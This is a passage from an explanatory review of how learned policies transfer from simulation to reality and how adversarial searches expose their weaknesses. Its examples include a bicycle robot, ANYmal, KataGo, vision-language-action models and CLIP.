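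Reinforcement learning reduced the importance of randomisation. Jin and colleagues retrained a modified version of the model by imitation in an unvaried simulator, and it succeeded in 5.6 per cent of real trials on average. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward for success. This raised the average to 33.4 per cent when they used the same unvaried simulator and to 42.8 per cent when they used a randomised one, so most of the improvement came without randomisation of the environment. This may be because a policy makes mistakes during reinforcement learning and has to recover from them, which exposes it to situations absent from the demonstrations. Taking more random actions during training had also helped in CoinRun.

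Accurate physics mattered little in these tasks. Jin and colleagues cut simulated gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and friction from 0.5 to 0.001 in one setting. Realistic physics improved success on the real robot, but by less than realistic images did. A robot that has to balance depends on its dynamics all the time, but in these tasks the arms move to commanded positions and the objects mostly rest on a table until something touches them. A policy can therefore succeed even if its training simulation models falling and sliding inaccurately.

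### A bicycle that balanced only in simulation

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a riderless bicycle to race down mountain-bike trails. Motors drive the rear wheel, steer the fork and move a jointed upper body, which the robot uses to balance and jump. The policy sends 50 commands a second. It receives readings from the joints and motion sensors, and a map of 256 points on the ground ahead. Each point has a height and a label for whether it is part of the trail.

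The policy trained in simulation on 1,000 randomly generated pieces of terrain with more than 46 km of track in total. Friction coefficients ranged from 0.5 to 1.2, mass varied by 10 per cent either way, and the centre of mass shifted by up to 3 cm along each axis. Every 2 to 12 seconds, a push changed the bicycle's velocity by up to 0.6 m/s. The simulator also added noise to the sensor readings and mislabelled some points on the map.

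Jenelten and colleagues trained another policy without any randomisation or noise to see what these contributed. They tested both kinds of policy on 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels. The table gives the percentage that survived.

| Difficulty | Trained with randomisation | Trained without randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 94 | 95 |
| 1 | 93 | 97 |
| 2 | 92 | 97 |
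| 3 | 86 | 94 |
| 4 (hardest) | 78 | 88 |

The policy trained without randomisation survived more often at every level, though it was slightly slower. On the physical bicycle, however, policies trained without randomisation produced strong vibrations, and the robot fell immediately.

Jenelten and colleagues do not report how many trials these falls came from. The comparison is also imperfect, because both policies in the table trained for 3,000 iterations, whereas the standard setting for the trail policies was 16,000, and the study does not describe a ride by the randomised policy from the table. Still, the difference between riding a trail and falling immediately is too large for a few extra trials to overturn.

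The simulated test did not reveal the problem because Jenelten and colleagues switched randomisation off for the test as well. The bicycle had exactly the mass, friction and perfect sensors that the policy without randomisation had trained with, so the test stayed within that policy's training distribution. For the randomised policy, these conditions were one case among many. The test measured how well each policy could ride a bicycle that matched the simulator exactly, so it gave no information about what either would do when something deviated from the simulator.

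The study does not trace the cause of the vibrations, but a mechanism common in control engineering would fit. For example, a controller might measure the bicycle's lean and correct it at every step. A sharp controller subtracts 1.2 times the measured lean, and a gentle one subtracts 0.3 times the measured lean. The table shows how an initial lean of 1 changes over nine steps, with and without a one-step delay between measurement and correction.

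| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, no delay | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gentle, no delay | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sharp, with delay | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −1.40 | 1.91 | −2.55 |
| Gentle, with delay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The sharp controller is clearly better when there is no delay. With a delay, each of its corrections arrives after the lean has changed, so the bicycle swings further each time. At 50 steps a second, the nine steps take 0.18 seconds. A simulator without the delay would rank the two controllers in the wrong order, however many episodes it ran.

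The example also shows how randomisation can protect against an effect that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the simulator has no delay but adds noise to the measured lean. Both controllers then turn some of this noise into real swaying. The variance of the lean settles at 1.5 times the variance of the noise for the sharp controller, but only 0.18 times for the gentle one. If the noise is large enough, training will favour gentle corrections, which happen to work even with a delay that was absent from training. Fujinami and colleagues left this kind of benefit for future theory. It covers only errors that call for the same sort of caution, so sensor noise would not prepare the policy for a tree root missing from its map.

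Jenelten and colleagues did not report testing the two policies in simulation with the disturbances switched on, which might have revealed the difference. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, ran such a test for a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed properties and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10 per cent. The first earned slightly more reward during training (428 against 398), but over 1,000 test episodes with varied properties it earned 440 and the second earned 643.

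That test favoured the randomised policy, because it had trained on varied properties. Haridevan and colleagues also did not fly either policy on a real drone. Their nine real flights used a different policy for a different task, following a path indoors at low speed, and the drone stayed within about 20 cm of the path on average. Those flights show that a policy from their simulator can fly a real drone, but they provide no evidence about randomisation because there was no second policy for comparison.

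### Doing without randomisation

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie, Da and colleagues questioned whether legged robots need randomised physics in training. They trained policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed physics, and reported that the policies walked on the real robot without any adaptation. They concluded that other design decisions can also determine whether a policy transfers.

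This result is compatible with the bicycle's falls. In the example above, an engineer could limit the controller to gentle corrections, and it would tolerate the delay without training on noise. Randomisation is one way to obtain such a controller, and it is most useful when the engineers don't know which limits to set. A four-legged robot also has more ways to recover from a poor command than a bicycle does. The bicycle's reward already penalised abrupt commands, but these penalties were evidently not enough on their own.

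A more accurate simulator can also partly substitute for randomisation. In 2018, Tan and colleagues trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot and gallop. They modelled its motors and delays more accurately and also randomised its physics. Engineers usually want a robot that works, so they tend to use every technique they have, which makes it hard to tell how much any one of them contributed.

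The control of legged robots now relies much more on learning than it did in 2009. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes Learning Locomotion, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Six teams received the same four-legged robot, LittleDog, and four had completed the challenge by the time the programme ended in 2009. Learning made up only a small part of their software. It has since become common to train the whole walking policy in simulation, adding noise to the robot's properties and surroundings to make the policy more robust.

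ETH Zurich developed a controller of this kind for its robot ANYmal. Team CERBERUS used it in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition in tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves, and won the final in 2021. The test was demanding partly because the organisers designed the course, so the engineers could not choose ground that suited their robot. But the teams differed in sensors, mapping and strategy as well as in how their robots learned to walk, so the result does not isolate the effect of randomised training.

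### From finding a block to turning a cube

In a 2017 study, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, and a robot using it to grasp objects among clutter succeeded in 38 of 40 trials. The grasping motion was programmed in advance, so the trials mainly tested the detector.

OpenAI's robot hand had a harder task, because it learned both vision and movement in simulation. Akkaya and colleagues used ordinary software to work out the moves for solving a Rubik's cube, and the hand had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The researchers ran the trials in a purpose-built cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked the fingertips.

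Vision alone was not always accurate enough to tell how far each face had turned, so for some experiments the team used a cube with sensors inside. The commercial version registered only quarter turns, and the team rebuilt it to measure angles to within about 5 degrees. They also extended the rubber on the fingertips, made the wrist tendon last more than three times as long, and set each motor's maximum force manually, which prevented breakages better than their automatic methods.

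In the main comparison, Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten trials with the same official scramble, using the sensor cube. The policy trained with hand-set ranges never got halfway through the sequence. The best policy trained with automatically widened ranges got halfway in six trials and finished in two. It had also trained for much longer, so the method of choosing the ranges may explain only part of the difference. Results were worse when the face positions also came from the cameras.

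The team also interfered with the hand in ways the simulation had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and pushed the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still carry out most moves, though less well than usual. These demonstrations tested conditions outside the training range more directly than the scored trials did. But the researchers chose the disturbances themselves and ran too few demonstrations to estimate a failure rate.

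More recent projects have moved on to everyday objects and unfamiliar rooms. MolmoBot, which the research institute Ai2 released in March 2026, was trained only in simulation. FetchMan (2026) has a reported success rate of 73.3 per cent at fetching single objects in new scenes. Such percentages are hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since this one could mean 22 successes out of 30 or 220 out of 300. Readers also need to know who chose the rooms and objects, and whether they did so before or after seeing where the robot had trouble.

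### Seventy-nine runs on one trail

Jenelten and colleagues reported their bicycle trials in unusual detail, including the failures. They began indoors with a separate policy for an obstacle course, where a motion-capture system supplied the robot's position. The bicycle had to weave between poles, accelerate up a ramp, jump a gap of 1.2 m, land on a staircase and stop upright. The policy succeeded in 99 per cent of simulated runs. In ten consecutive real attempts on the last day of testing, it succeeded eight times and fell twice, both times just after landing.

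Those ten attempts came after several months in which the team adjusted the randomisation and the course. Some earlier failures had never occurred in simulation. The bicycle could fly over the whole staircase and land on the floor if it took the ramp too fast, and its rear wheel hit the edge of the stairs if it was too slow. Hitting the edge was a workable way to land in simulation, but on the real robot it burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. The engineers had used real failures to adjust the training, as with the hand-set ranges for OpenAI's robot hand, so the eight successes are weak evidence about any other course.

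The bicycle next rode a flat indoor circuit marked out in white fleece, using its own sensors instead of the motion-capture system. It completed 130 laps in a row, at 6.85 seconds per lap compared with 6.1 seconds in simulation. This is good evidence of reliability under nearly constant conditions but little evidence about other conditions, because every lap had the same turns on the same floor.

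The team then took the bicycle to a 969 m mountain-bike trail in Zurich and made 79 runs on four days in April and May 2026. The main result comes from six of these runs, which together covered 946 m at an average of 3.26 m/s. The bicycle never rode the whole trail in a single run. Its longest run was 242 m, and the median, excluding one bad day when the team stopped early, was about 74 m.

Excluding that day, only two of the remaining 69 runs ended with the bicycle balancing at a standstill. Jenelten and colleagues sorted the other 67 by the main cause of failure.

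| Cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The bicycle left the trail | 23 |
| A wheel slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| The bicycle hit a narrow obstacle such as a root or thin trunk | 14 |
| The map showed the path ahead wrongly | 10 |

By this count, at least four of the six selected runs must also have ended in failure. They were successful in the sense that each covered its section of the trail before the robot stopped or fell. The six runs alone show that the bicycle can ride every section, but not how often it succeeds.

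The causes of failure also show the limits of randomisation. The team varied friction widely in training and deliberately chose cautious ranges, yet slipping still ended 20 runs. The policy cannot detect loose gravel before the wheel is on it, and by then a bicycle in a tight turn may be unable to recover. Roots and thin trunks can fall between the points of the map, which are 20 cm apart, so varying their size or position in training would not have made them visible. Tall grass, by contrast, appeared on the map as a solid wall. Jenelten and colleagues conclude that the robot's perception limited its performance more than its dynamics did.

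A single trail is also a narrow sample of the conditions a mountain bike might meet, and this one was a held-out environment only for the riding policy, which had trained on artificial trails. The network that recognises the trail in camera images had trained on thousands of labelled pictures from the team's own outdoor recordings. On 8 April, the median run on the lower part of the trail was 77 m. By 24 April, the trees had new leaves, the grass was flowering and patches of shade covered the path. The network marked 12 per cent of the path the robot drove along as impassable, up from 3 per cent, and the median run on the lower part fell to 25 m. The team stopped after ten runs, filmed the trail again and retrained the network before the next test.

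## Deliberate searches for failure

On the Zurich trail, the bicycle rode over whatever gravel, roots and grass happened to be there. Trials like these, and tests with random disturbances, show how a policy copes with typical conditions, but they can miss failures that occur only after several small disturbances in a particular order. In an *adversarial search*, an optimiser looks for such failures by varying the conditions within limits that the engineers set and keeping the variations that make the policy do worse.

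### How a second policy finds a fall

Pushes in random directions on a walking robot mostly cancel out, but pushes that follow its sway add up, as they do on a playground swing. Suppose a fall takes seven pushes in a row, each in one particular direction out of eight. A random sequence has a 1 in 8⁷ chance (about 1 in 2.1 million) of matching, so a test with 1,000 random sequences will almost certainly miss the fall. If each correct push makes the robot lean a little further, a search in a simulator can find the sequence in at most 56 trial pushes by trying all eight directions at each step and keeping the one that makes the robot lean furthest.

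In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a four-legged robot. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, against a finished walking policy that no longer changed, whereas some methods use an adversary throughout the policy's training. At each time step, the adversary received the robot's observations and output a disturbance. It lost reward for every step on which the robot stayed up. It gained some when the robot tilted, rocked or exceeded its torque limits, which guided its learning before it had caused a first fall. A penalty on large network weights kept the disturbances smooth, because without it the adversary jumped between opposite extremes, which real disturbances rarely do.

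Shi and colleagues tried a more obvious reward for the adversary, the negative of the walking policy's own reward, but the robot did not fall. Their walking reward is zero for a fall but negative for walking badly, so this adversary scored higher by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly.

### Three controllers for one robot

The study attacked three main controllers for ETH Zurich's ANYmal robot. They differed in what they were trained on and in what the adversary could change.

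| Controller | Random pushes in training | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without a view of the terrain | None | Pushes of up to 100 N | Fell in simulation |
| Similar, but with a view of the terrain | Up to 100 N | Pushes of up to 100 N | Fell in simulation |
| ETH field controller | Yes, with other variation | Commands, and orientation errors of up to 3° | Fell in simulation and lost its balance on the real robot |

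With the simple controller, the robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. Horizontal pushes of at most 100 N along each axis acted on its body, about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. Shi and colleagues first ran four standard tests: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum pushes in random directions that changed at the same rate, and a single 0.2-second shove. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. The absence of falls in the standard tests is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent under those tests.

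The adversary could change its push at every control step, which may explain some of that difference. A random test with equally fast changes would have been a fairer comparison. The study also compared a slower adversary with 100 volunteers who had a background in robotics. The volunteers used joysticks to push a robot running the same simple controller and to override its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes, and only three of them made the robot fall, after 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average. The adversary could apply the same pushes and overrides, but it could change them only five times a second and did not receive the joint readings. It made the robot fall in 1.38 seconds on average.

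Five minutes is a short time to learn an unfamiliar task, so the contest doesn't show what a determined expert could find. But it suggests that an engineer learns little about how a robot handles longer sequences by shoving it a few times and watching it recover.

The simple controller was trained without random pushes. To test whether domain randomisation would help, Shi and colleagues trained a separate controller with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It still fell when an adversary applied learned pushes within the same limit. Training had covered every individual push the adversary could use, but the sequences that caused falls had almost no chance of occurring.

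Training with random pushes did help. Lowering the adversary's maximum force until the robot stays up gives a rough measure of robustness, and by this measure the controller withstood larger pushes than one trained without random pushes. A better adversary might topple the robot with less force, so the measured limit can overstate a controller's robustness.

The third controller was the one team CERBERUS used in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. Shi and colleagues let the adversary alter the speed and turning commands and add errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its orientation. No disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds. On flat ground, these small disturbances toppled the robot in simulation. The real robot lost its balance in the same way, and the researchers stopped the run before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors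 down to 2° or less, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

The errors are realistic in size. The researchers compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, and found peak errors of almost 3°. These errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground.

In simulation, the adversary could also push the feet with up to 15 N. Commands, orientation errors or pushes alone never toppled the robot running the field controller, but any two of them together did. This controller would therefore have passed tests that vary one property at a time. A similar attack in simulation toppled another robot whose controller plans its movements from a physical model, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

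### Retraining on the falls

Shi and colleagues then continued training the field controller in simulation, where it faced the adversary in 5 per cent of cases and the usual random disturbances in the rest. They kept the adversary's share low because frequent attacks can make a policy too cautious. New adversaries failed to topple the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also stayed up when an operator pushed it during the attack. The old controller quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, while the retrained one recovered.

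In ordinary walking, the repair changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four kinds of terrain, and Shi and colleagues found no significant loss of performance.

An adversary that topples a robot has shown that a weakness exists, at least in the simulator. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the adversary may have had too little training or the wrong reward, like the one that only made the robot walk badly. Each training run also tends to converge on one way of toppling the robot, so it can miss others.

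A further demonstration with the simple controller shows that fixing one weakness can leave another. This time the researchers trained it with random pushes, but only roughly forwards and backwards. A first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes but still fell when a second adversary pushed it to the right. Its resistance improved on both sides only after another round of retraining.

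The repair is therefore good evidence that the field controller can withstand the kinds of attack the researchers tried, but it is not a formal guarantee, even within the tested limits. The adversaries never altered the controller's map of the terrain, made up of 208 height readings, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

### Go programs that lose to a weak player

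Researchers have taken this cycle of attack and repair much further in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It can search ahead before each move, and it plays better the more positions it examines.

The adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

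| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo, searching 4,096 positions per move, already plays much better than the best humans. The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group.

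KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the repaired program, the adversary used a slightly different form of the same strategy to win 47 per cent of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

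In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more ambitious repairs. The first trained KataGo on attack positions for longer. The second ran nine rounds of training, each teaching an adversary to beat the program and then the program to beat that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new adversaries did against each.

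| Repair | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

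Each row comes from a different adversary, so the rows can't be used to rank the repairs. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds needed less than 5 per cent of the program's training compute. It won only 4 per cent once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Repairs and deeper search both made attacks harder but not impossible.

After the nine rounds, the program won most of its games against each adversary it had trained against. Most of the new adversaries still attacked ring-shaped groups, with variations a human player could easily handle. The program had apparently learned responses to particular examples rather than the general rule. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. If they are right, this is a concern for the self-play driving policies too.

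It is unclear why the robot's repair held when the repairs in Go did not. The robot's adversary could make only small changes, so there may have been fewer weaknesses to find. The search for attacks in Go also lasted longer. Over its nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. More effort against the robot might also have found new weaknesses.

### Changing the scene around a robot arm

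Engineers can also look for weaknesses without an optimiser, by listing the ways a scene might change and testing each one. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language-action models, the type of policy used in the tabletop trials by Jin and colleagues. It alters LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks on which many models score above 90 per cent, to produce 10,030 versions covering seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of three models in the initial tests.

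| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest double the camera's distance or move it tens of degrees around the scene, so a low score under those changes doesn't mean that a small camera movement would have the same effect. The three models score almost the same on the standard tasks but differ greatly under most of the changes.

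High scores in such a test can also mislead. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle reworded instructions well, so the researchers tested it with no instruction. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the model often still reached for the original object. Rewording had made little difference largely because the model ignored the instructions, much as the CoinRun policy had ignored the coin.

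They also combined changes in pairs. If two changes each reduce success from 100 to 80 per cent and their effects are independent, applying both should reduce it to 64 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT's measured success rates were consistently lower than this calculation predicts. This result and the attacks on the field controller, which worked only in combination, are reasons to distrust tests that change one property at a time.

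Fei and colleagues continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes, which amounts to domain randomisation. Its overall score on the altered tasks rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent, though the gains were uneven. The score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with new starting positions. The same automated process produced the training and test scenes, so the gains may not extend to kinds of change that process doesn't produce.

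Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2 per cent on the original tasks. Its success rate with new starting positions, one of the worst categories in 2025, is 96.2 per cent. According to the paper, its method does not by itself solve the problem of changes in viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene.

### Searching for scenes that cause failure

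An optimiser can find harder scenes than those in a fixed list or a random draw. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared random changes to scenes with optimised ones. Its optimiser draws a batch of scenes, identifies the ones that disrupt the model most, and shifts its next draws towards them. OpenVLA, an older model, failed in 23.5 per cent of ordinary trials, 56 per cent with random object orientations, and 83 per cent with optimised orientations. The search did not require the task to remain solvable, so some of these scenes may have been impossible for any policy.

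A year later, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. They searched over 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and a lamp, and some colours. The model attempted each scene four times, and the search excluded scenes where the model failed every time. To avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly, the method grouped scenes by the model's internal activity at the start of an attempt and looked for difficult scenes in each group.

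Randomly sampled scenes close to the standard one were too easy for the stronger models, while scenes sampled uniformly from the whole range were mostly too hard. None of the 800 uniformly sampled scenes produced a mix of successes and failures for one model, π0-FAST.

Zhao and colleagues then retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes and tested it on other scenes from the same search and on scenes from two simpler searches. The table gives success rates before and after retraining, in per cent.

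| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 → 89.6 | 96.2 → 93.8 | 98.4 → 95.6 |
| From random draws near the standard scene | 29.2 → 48.7 | 56.3 → 78.1 | 77.4 → 88.1 |
| From a search for failures alone | 27.9 → 29.8 | 45.8 → 75.8 | 55.0 → 58.0 |
| From the search for varied failures | 54.8 → 56.1 | 47.2 → 69.1 | 38.0 → 81.8 |

Every model improved on every set of difficult scenes, though some gains were tiny, and did slightly worse on the standard tasks. π0.5 improved greatly on scenes from its own search, but hardly any of that gain carried over to scenes from the search that targeted only failures. As in Go, learning to handle the failures already found didn't reliably prepare the model for others. Zhao and colleagues also report that retraining improved transfer to a real arm, tested on two tasks with 20 trials per task for each model.

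Ignoring scenes where the model always fails removes impossible tasks, but it also removes solvable tasks that this model can never do. Those may be its most serious weaknesses, and the method has no successful attempts to use in fixing them.

### Failures without an opponent

A Go program has opponents who want to win, and people began to exploit KataGo's weakness once they knew about it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. However, KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before their work. Ordinary play may almost never lead to such positions. One could argue that failures found by an optimiser matter little outside games and deliberate attacks, since a robot crossing a wet floor, for example, has no opponent trying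 to make it fall.

The argument is weaker when robots work for a long time or in large numbers. If random pushes came five times a second without a break in the seven-push example, the fatal sequence would occur about once every five days on one robot and about once every 70 minutes in a fleet of 100. Real pushes are much less frequent, but a company with thousands of robots still has to consider failures that no single test programme would reveal.

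Real disturbances also depend on what the robot is doing. A slip makes the orientation estimate worse just when the robot needs it most, and an operator who sees the robot stumble may change the command abruptly. Independent random draws rarely produce such combinations. An adversary that reacts to the robot's state can produce them, although there is no evidence that they match the ones that occur in real use.

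The limits of the search therefore matter a great deal, and like a training range, they can be too narrow or too wide. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem for adversaries used in training.

Lanier and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and is penalised for a failed attempt. An unrestricted adversary can put the bowl in the locked cabinet, which teaches the robot not to try even when the bowl is within reach. They therefore penalise the adversary for any condition in which no policy could earn at least a chosen reward, and the robot then learns to look for the bowl. This rule excludes impossible conditions, but the adversary can still choose solvable ones that would never occur in practice.

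The search on the ETH field controller showed that errors in the orientation estimate, about as large as those the robot already makes, could contribute to a fall. This gave engineers a reason to improve the estimate or retrain the controller, even without a probability of failure. To work out how often the original controller would fall in use, they would also need to know how often such errors coincide with commands that help cause a fall.

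## Broad data without a simulator

Engineers have to list the properties that may vary before they can set a training range or limit an adversary, but they can collect real data without such a list. A company that wants a robot to tidy kitchens can record demonstrations in a hundred real ones, which will differ in lighting, layout, drawer handles and many other ways that nobody would think to put in a simulator. The drawback is that nobody sets the training distribution p(ξ) any more. It depends on which homes the company could get into or, for images from the web, on what people chose to upload. It is also harder to inspect. An engineer can look up a simulator's friction range in a settings file, but finding out how many of 200 million web images are drawings takes a research project.

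### Training on every distortion but one

An early experiment with photographs showed that training on more varied images can have only a narrow benefit. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested whether training on some kinds of image distortion prepares a network for others. The networks sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

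The researchers first trained a separate network on each kind of distortion. Each network beat human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, it sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes worse.

The most striking failures involved two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other.

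Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on a broader mix of images. For each training image, they randomly picked one of eight manipulations and its strength, which amounts to domain randomisation applied to photographs. They left out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for another, so each network still trained on the other kind of noise. Both networks became accurate on all eight manipulations they trained on. On the noise they had not trained on, they were right only 11 to 14 per cent of the time, whereas a network specialised in that noise exceeded 70 per cent.

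The study does not establish why, but a simple shortcut would produce this result. A network could learn to ignore pixels that are purely black or white, which would remove salt-and-pepper noise almost completely. The same shortcut would not remove uniform noise, which alters every pixel without making any stand out. Varying the strength of the salt-and-pepper noise would not expose this weakness, because the shortcut works at most strengths.

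These 2018 results cover one network design, and the researchers left only the two kinds of noise out of training, which were among the hardest distortions. A network might have coped better with a kind of blur it had not trained on. People did better than standard networks on nearly all the distortions in the study, many of which they had never seen before, so broad robustness is possible in principle. Geirhos and colleagues cite later work of their own in which networks that relied more on shape and less on texture did much better on many distortions. The benefit of training on varied images therefore seems to depend on which features a network learns to use from them, as well as on how many kinds of distortion they include.

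### Five explanations for CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI's image model CLIP appeared to have much of the robustness that earlier networks lacked. CLIP was trained to match each of 400 million images to the text that came with it. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest match.

Most earlier image classifiers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, and did worse on new pictures of the same kinds of objects. On ImageNetV2, which repeats the original collection process, accuracy dropped by 12 percentage points for a typical model but only 6 for CLIP. CLIP also did unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles against varied backgrounds.

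Models that are better on ImageNet also tend to be better on the new collections, so researchers correct for this. They fit a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new collection from its ImageNet accuracy, using ordinary ImageNet-trained models. A model's *effective robustness* is then

accuracy on the new collection − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

For example, suppose ordinary models with 75 per cent accuracy on ImageNet get 63 per cent on ImageNetV2. If a new model also gets 75 per cent on ImageNet but 69 per cent on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

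CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and many people suspected that learning from language explained its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Random subsets of the same collection, in earlier studies | None |
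| Text in training | The same 463,622 ImageNet pictures with their original captions or with category labels | None |
| Phrases used for classification | More than 100 combinations of phrases and category names | No more than mixing in random guesses would produce |
| Training by matching pairs | Several methods of this type, trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Choice of images | Photographs from the website Flickr instead of ImageNet | Clear increase |

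For the last comparison, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A CLIP model trained on them reached 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on the new collections. The researchers then took a network that had learned from the same photographs without text and trained it as a classifier on 1.7 million of them, which they labelled by searching the captions for category names. Without a language model, this network reached 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the new collections, with effective robustness similar to CLIP's.

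Language still helps indirectly, because people have already captioned a huge variety of pictures and developers can train on these without paying anyone to label them.

The experiments show that the choice of images matters most, but they don't identify which property of the images is responsible. Training on varied photographs may give a model features that also work for drawings, or CLIP may simply have trained on many drawings from the web.

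### Taking the drawings out

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and others tested a version of the second explanation by deleting training images that closely resembled the test images. CLIP still did well, which seemed to support the first explanation. But drawings that didn't closely resemble any test image stayed in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures still there.

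This time they removed the whole style. They started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Renditions are pictures with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches and paintings. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, set so that 98 per cent of the images assigned to each style belonged there. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong style.

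They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, in per cent.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
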